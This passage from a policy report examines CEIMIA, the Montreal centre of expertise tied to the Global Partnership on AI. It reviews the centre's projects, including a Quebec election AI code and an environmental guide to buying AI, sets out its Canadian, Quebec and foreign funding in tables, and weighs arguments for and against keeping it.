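The parties gave different accounts of what they had agreed to. The Coalition's director said the party had committed to not using AI during the campaign, and Québec solidaire's spokesperson said all the parties had agreed not to use it for electoral purposes. The Liberal leader wanted Quebec to embrace AI's opportunities while keeping its political use transparent, responsible and secure. IVADO's description of the code is closer to the Liberal position. A party that used AI to draft a leaflet and labelled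 it as such would apparently comply with the code but break the promise as Québec solidaire understood it.

Even so, this is the clearest case of adoption among CEIMIA's recent projects, because the parties made public commitments. It is harder to judge whether they kept them, because IVADO's announcement came before the vote and does not mention any monitoring or penalties.

CEIMIA's smaller projects range from Quebec to Cameroon. "Own" in the table means work outside GPAI's associated projects.

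| Project | Group | Partners | Output or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa strategy | Own | None named | Published September 2024; a five-year plan |
| Responsible AI laboratory, Cameroon | Own | University of Yaoundé II; IDRC | Feasibility study; workshop planned for April 2025 |
| Finding French-language culture online | Own | Research partners not named | A measure for streaming platforms; a legal analysis |
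| SimuvAction | Associated | Inria and NICT, through the student project | Practical learning and international exchange |
| Sandy Bay data pilot | Own, with a GPAI tool | Animikii; Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation | Announced in 2026 |
| Environmental guide to buying AI | Own | IVADO; Future Earth Canada | 48 practices, November 2026 |

Under its Africa strategy, CEIMIA plans to mentor AI teams, help African Union members write national strategies, train local experts and carry out applied research. The mentoring draws on its experience in West Africa. The Yaoundé laboratory is part of the training work. Fallaha's introduction to the 2024–25 report lists the laboratory as launched, but the detailed account describes only a feasibility study and a three-day workshop to discuss the "future laboratory".

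The French-language project deals with a problem for Quebec's cultural policy. A song or film may be on a streaming platform and still never reach people who might like it. CEIMIA's researchers developed a mathematical measure of how easily a platform's recommendation system brings such works to users' attention. The measure gives engineers and social scientists a common definition, but applying it to a commercial service would require the platform's cooperation.

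The guide to buying AI is the most recent of these projects. According to IVADO (2026), it is mainly for purchasing staff in public bodies and covers the energy, water and minerals that AI systems use and the electronic waste they produce. The first of its six steps is to question whether the organisation needs AI. Later steps cover writing the tender, training staff and measuring the environmental performance of the system bought. A chart helps buyers start with practices that are easy to adopt and likely to have a large effect.

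CIRAIG, a research centre attached to two Montreal universities, researched and wrote the guide, so CEIMIA acted more as a sponsor and coordinator than as an author. The Quebec government advised on the guide and sat on its expert committee. Its involvement should help the guide reach the province's public buyers, but IVADO does not report any government commitment to use it.

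## Who pays for CEIMIA, and the case for and against keeping it

CEIMIA has depended on core funding, which pays for staff and other running costs, and on project grants. The governments of Canada and Quebec promised the core funding, while most of the larger project grants came from abroad, especially from the British government. The federal core grant ran until 30 September 2025, and public records do not show what replaced it.

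### Core funding from Canada and Quebec

In September 2019 the federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years for the centre's activities, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada. Quebec had already awarded C$5 million to Montréal International to create or attract an international AI organisation. By the launch in June 2020, the federal money was meant to support both GPAI and the centre, according to BetaKit's *Canada, France officially launch global initiative to advance responsible use of AI*, so CEIMIA could not expect to receive all of it.

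The grant that followed was smaller than the pledge. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a non-repayable contribution of C$8,818,000 to Montréal International for operating costs. The money came from Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions, a federal agency that supports the province's economy. The entry does not name CEIMIA but almost certainly refers to it. The agreement began on 9 July 2020, the day CEIMIA started work, and was meant to help establish a new international non-governmental AI organisation in Montreal, which Montréal International was doing at the time. The entry does not show how much of the money Montréal International passed on.

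The version of the agreement that the Government of Canada published in 2020 had an end date of 31 March 2025. An amendment dated 8 March 2025 extended the agreement to 30 September without adding money, so CEIMIA probably had some of the grant left. Over the full period, the grant averages about C$1.7 million a year.

Under GPAI's concept note, Canada, France and Japan each continue to fund their own centre "as per the current arrangement". The note does not set an amount or duration, or cover what happens if a country stops paying.

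The same federal agency is giving Montréal International another C$7 million between February 2026 and December 2029. This is poor evidence of new money for CEIMIA, because the Government of Canada describes it as support for attracting foreign investment and international organisations, which is Montréal International's ordinary business. Quebec gave IVADO C$8 million in May 2024, partly for operating costs (IVADO, 2024). The province was therefore willing to help fund a Montreal AI organisation's running costs, but this grant was not for CEIMIA.

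CEIMIA's latest activity report covers the year to March 2025, before the federal grant ended. The accounting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton audited that year's accounts and found that they fairly presented CEIMIA's finances. However, the report omits the figures, so CEIMIA's income, payroll and reserves are unknown.

Governments may still have been paying for CEIMIA after the grant's end date. CEIMIA and its partners released their guide to buying AI in November 2026, more than a year after that date, so CEIMIA was still covering its costs. The money may have come from savings, project income, or a new grant under another organisation's name, as in 2020.

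The federal government has been more open about its support for the three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Six days after the amendment to the Montréal International grant, it extended its agreement with Mila to 2026–27. It had also set aside C$24 million over two years for the three institutes, according to *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a Government of Canada briefing for the AI minister.

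That briefing lists who receives funding under the latest phase of the older national AI strategy, and CEIMIA is not on the list. CEIMIA's known federal grant came from a regional development programme, so its absence is less worrying than it looks. But this separate funding also means that CEIMIA does not automatically benefit when the government renews its support for the national institutes.

### The "AI for All" strategy

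The federal government released a new national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it announced earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The strategy mainly aims to increase public trust in AI, get more businesses to use it and make Canada less dependent on foreign technology.

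The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* does not name CEIMIA in its overview of Canadian research, which lists the three national institutes, the research funder CIFAR and a group of industry partnerships. Its chapters on safety and on public understanding of AI do not name CEIMIA either. In those chapters, the government promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme and C$30 million for digital skills training in schools. It plans to build on the national institutes' work to improve AI literacy, and cites Amii, which trains 125,000 students a year.

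CEIMIA (2026) welcomed the strategy the same day. It offered to help carry out the strategy by giving officials and companies practical tools already tested in other countries, and Fallaha said it could help improve literacy and trust. The statement mentions no funding or assigned role. CEIMIA would have had good reason to announce a grant, though it might have waited for a signed agreement.

CEIMIA's work does match some of the government's goals. The government wants to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation, support Indigenous-led AI and promote the French language, and CEIMIA has recent projects on all three. The government also wants to work with allies on common standards, the subject of CEIMIA's interoperability report. But under the same heading it plans joint investment and help for Canadian companies in foreign markets, which are further from CEIMIA's experience.

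### Money for projects

CEIMIA puts the total value of the projects it has taken part in at just over C$12.1 million. This is not its income, since project partners may have received or spent part of the money. About C$4 million of the total was seed money for starting projects, and C$8.1 million was later support for expanding them. CEIMIA itemises these contributions:

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
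|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | C$3.6 million | Data justice and data trusts |
| United Kingdom | C$2.1 million over three years | A database to support carbon neutrality |
| Singapore | C$1.5 million | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Centres of excellence in four countries | C$584,000 | Joint projects |
| Philanthropic donors | C$475,000 | Projects with Canadian partners or poorer countries |
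| IDRC | C$435,000 | Projects supporting low- and middle-income countries |
| Not named | C$200,000 | Making French-language content easier to find |

The British government provided C$5.7 million, almost two-thirds of the itemised money and nearly half of the C$12.1 million. IDRC and the philanthropic donors together provided less than C$1 million. CEIMIA nonetheless calls this funding a diversified portfolio that secures its current activities.

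The largest grants also predate the merger. CEIMIA had listed the British and Singaporean grants a year earlier, and since then only its figure for the British data projects had risen, by C$0.3 million. CEIMIA's published figures therefore show few, if any, large new grants from foreign governments in the first months of the integrated partnership. That may reflect the timing of grants more than any loss of interest.

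Google's charitable arm is one of CEIMIA's philanthropic donors. In March 2024 it announced a total of $2.7 million for CIFAR, Amii and CEIMIA, according to *New research grants to bolster Canada's AI ecosystem* by Geremia (2024), who heads Google in Canada. Geremia did not give each recipient's share. If CEIMIA counted its share as philanthropy, that share was at most C$475,000.

For 2025–26, CEIMIA planned to become more resilient by diversifying its revenue and strengthening the Network of Centres. It expected its existing projects, partnerships and growing international influence to help, but set no revenue target and named no likely funders. It also warned that the international political situation was affecting its work.

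Project grants cannot fully replace core funding. A government that pays for an energy database may contribute to the office costs of building it, but it has little reason to pay for CEIMIA's work in the Plenary or for its staff between projects. CEIMIA also needs its own money to start projects. By CEIMIA's figures, projects drew about two dollars of later support for every dollar of seed money. If that seed money came from the core grant, as seems likely, losing the grant would also make it harder to attract outside partners.

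### What CEIMIA offers

The Brookings essay, the main outside assessment of GPAI, covers GPAI's original design, not the centres' work since the merger. The arguments here for and against keeping CEIMIA are therefore mostly inferences from official documents and CEIMIA's reports, not the positions of named critics or supporters.

The best reason to keep CEIMIA is that it tests tools with their intended users. CEIMIA's data-sharing roadmap changed as a result of its three pilots, whereas none of the concept note's procedures for official outputs includes a practical trial.

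Consultants ran those pilots, and a government that wanted a single pilot could hire them directly, without CEIMIA. But somebody also has to recruit governments in several countries, pay for the early work and maintain the tool after the consultants finish. CEIMIA has continued to promote the roadmap and has found an Indigenous community to try it, which a consultancy would be unlikely to do without another contract.

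CEIMIA also has links with poorer countries. It counts 327 international partners that have contributed money or other resources to a project since 2021, including 76 in low- and middle-income countries. In 2024–25 its projects involved 107 researchers from ten such countries. It has worked with the governments of Cameroon, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, none of which was among the integrated partnership's 44 original members. Its projects can therefore reach governments that have no vote in the Plenary.

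These links may not require an office in Montreal. IDRC could fund African institutions directly, and African mentors already lead the West African scheme. If CEIMIA hands over its projects successfully, it will be less needed where it has worked. It could still help start similar schemes elsewhere if somebody pays for the first stage.

Third, CEIMIA claims it can bring governments, companies and researchers together as a neutral broker. Its governance partly supports this claim. The 2020 board included a federal and a Quebec official, but the eight directors in March 2025 came from universities, companies and other organisations, including the African Union's public health agency. CEIMIA also had 18 member organisations from several sectors.

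Yet CEIMIA also describes itself as a hub of Canada's and Quebec's AI diplomacy. It attended the 2025 AI summit in Paris as part of the Canadian delegation and called itself a Canadian voice in the discussions. It can't be fully neutral, because it has a national interest behind it. It may still be neutral enough for a project on energy data or privacy technology, where partners mainly need to trust it with money and information, as Britain and Singapore evidently did. That trust would matter less in a dispute over trade or export controls, where Canada has its own position.

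### Doubts about its purpose

CEIMIA may duplicate the work of other organisations. The integrated partnership has more than 500 experts, by CEIMIA's count. Canada also has its national AI institutes and a safety institute, while Quebec has IVADO, CEIMIA's partner on elections and green purchasing. The concept note allows members to nominate national AI institutes that could host projects and help them expand, with support from the centres. If nominated, Mila could take on some of CEIMIA's work.

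However, expert groups advise on policy and technical questions, and most of their members have other jobs and cannot manage contracts. Under the note, individual national institutes have no seat like CEIMIA's on the Steering Group. This is a good argument for keeping CEIMIA for international projects, but a weaker one for purely Canadian projects, which IVADO or Mila could run without a seat at the OECD.

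The associated label may also make it harder to raise money. A foreign government may be less willing to pay for a report that the Plenary has not approved, though approval matters less for a working tool such as Weave. CEIMIA therefore has a stronger case when it seeks money to build and test tools than when it proposes another set of recommendations.

CEIMIA has had domestic duties from the start, so its recent projects in Canada do not necessarily mean that it is drifting away from its international purpose. When the two governments announced the centre in 2019, they wanted it to study how to strengthen Canada's ability to commercialise and adopt AI, and to support the federal AI advisory council. CEIMIA's 2021 strategic plan included promoting Quebec and Canadian expertise. Specialists or organisations from Canada took part in 86% of its projects in 2024–25, compared with 78% over the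 whole period since 2021.

Domestic work may therefore be a sensible response to CEIMIA's funders, since a Canadian government can more easily justify paying for an election code in Quebec than for a database of British electricity use. But each domestic project risks making CEIMIA look more like its better-funded neighbours. The projects that best justify its funding while keeping it distinct are probably those that bring an international tool back to Canada, such as the pilot with the Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation.

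The last doubt is about fairness. Canada pays for a centre whose tools any country can use, while other members don't have to contribute. Other governments therefore have an incentive to let Canada, France and Japan pay. Britain and Singapore have paid for particular projects, but neither has taken on CEIMIA's running costs.

CEIMIA's federal grant came from a regional development programme, and the centre brings international meetings, contracts and contacts to Montreal. It also gives Canadian experts a way to influence projects in other countries. It is hard to judge whether these benefits are worth about C$1.7 million a year, because neither government has published an evaluation comparing them with the cost.

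### Comparison with Inria and NICT

The Paris and Tokyo centres belong to Inria and NICT, much larger public research institutes with missions and staff that do not depend on GPAI. If France or Japan cut its centre's funding, the host institute could keep a small team going, lend it researchers or move its employees to other work. CEIMIA is a separate non-profit and has to cover its own salaries and administration. A gap between grants that would inconvenience Inria could force CEIMIA to dismiss staff. This compares only the centres' structures, because CEIMIA and the OECD do not publish what France and Japan spend on their centres.

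A large host also has drawbacks, because its managers may have more urgent priorities than GPAI and could cut the centre's staff without much public notice. CEIMIA's own board sets its strategy, and as an independent non-profit it can take money from foreign governments and foundations and move into new subjects such as elections. This freedom helps explain why it has so many kinds of projects, but it also leaves CEIMIA responsible for finding the money.

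CEIMIA designed the Innovation Workshop and led the latest one. If CEIMIA shrank, the other centres, Inria and NICT, could organise future workshops themselves, but they would have to find more staff time and money or hold smaller events.

Canada could copy the French and Japanese model by moving CEIMIA into Mila or another large institute. This would reduce overheads and protect the team from short gaps in funding. But it would make CEIMIA a less convincing broker among Canadian institutes, which compete for some of the same public money. The concept note names CEIMIA as the Canadian centre and has no procedure for transferring its seat, so the other members would probably have to agree to the change.
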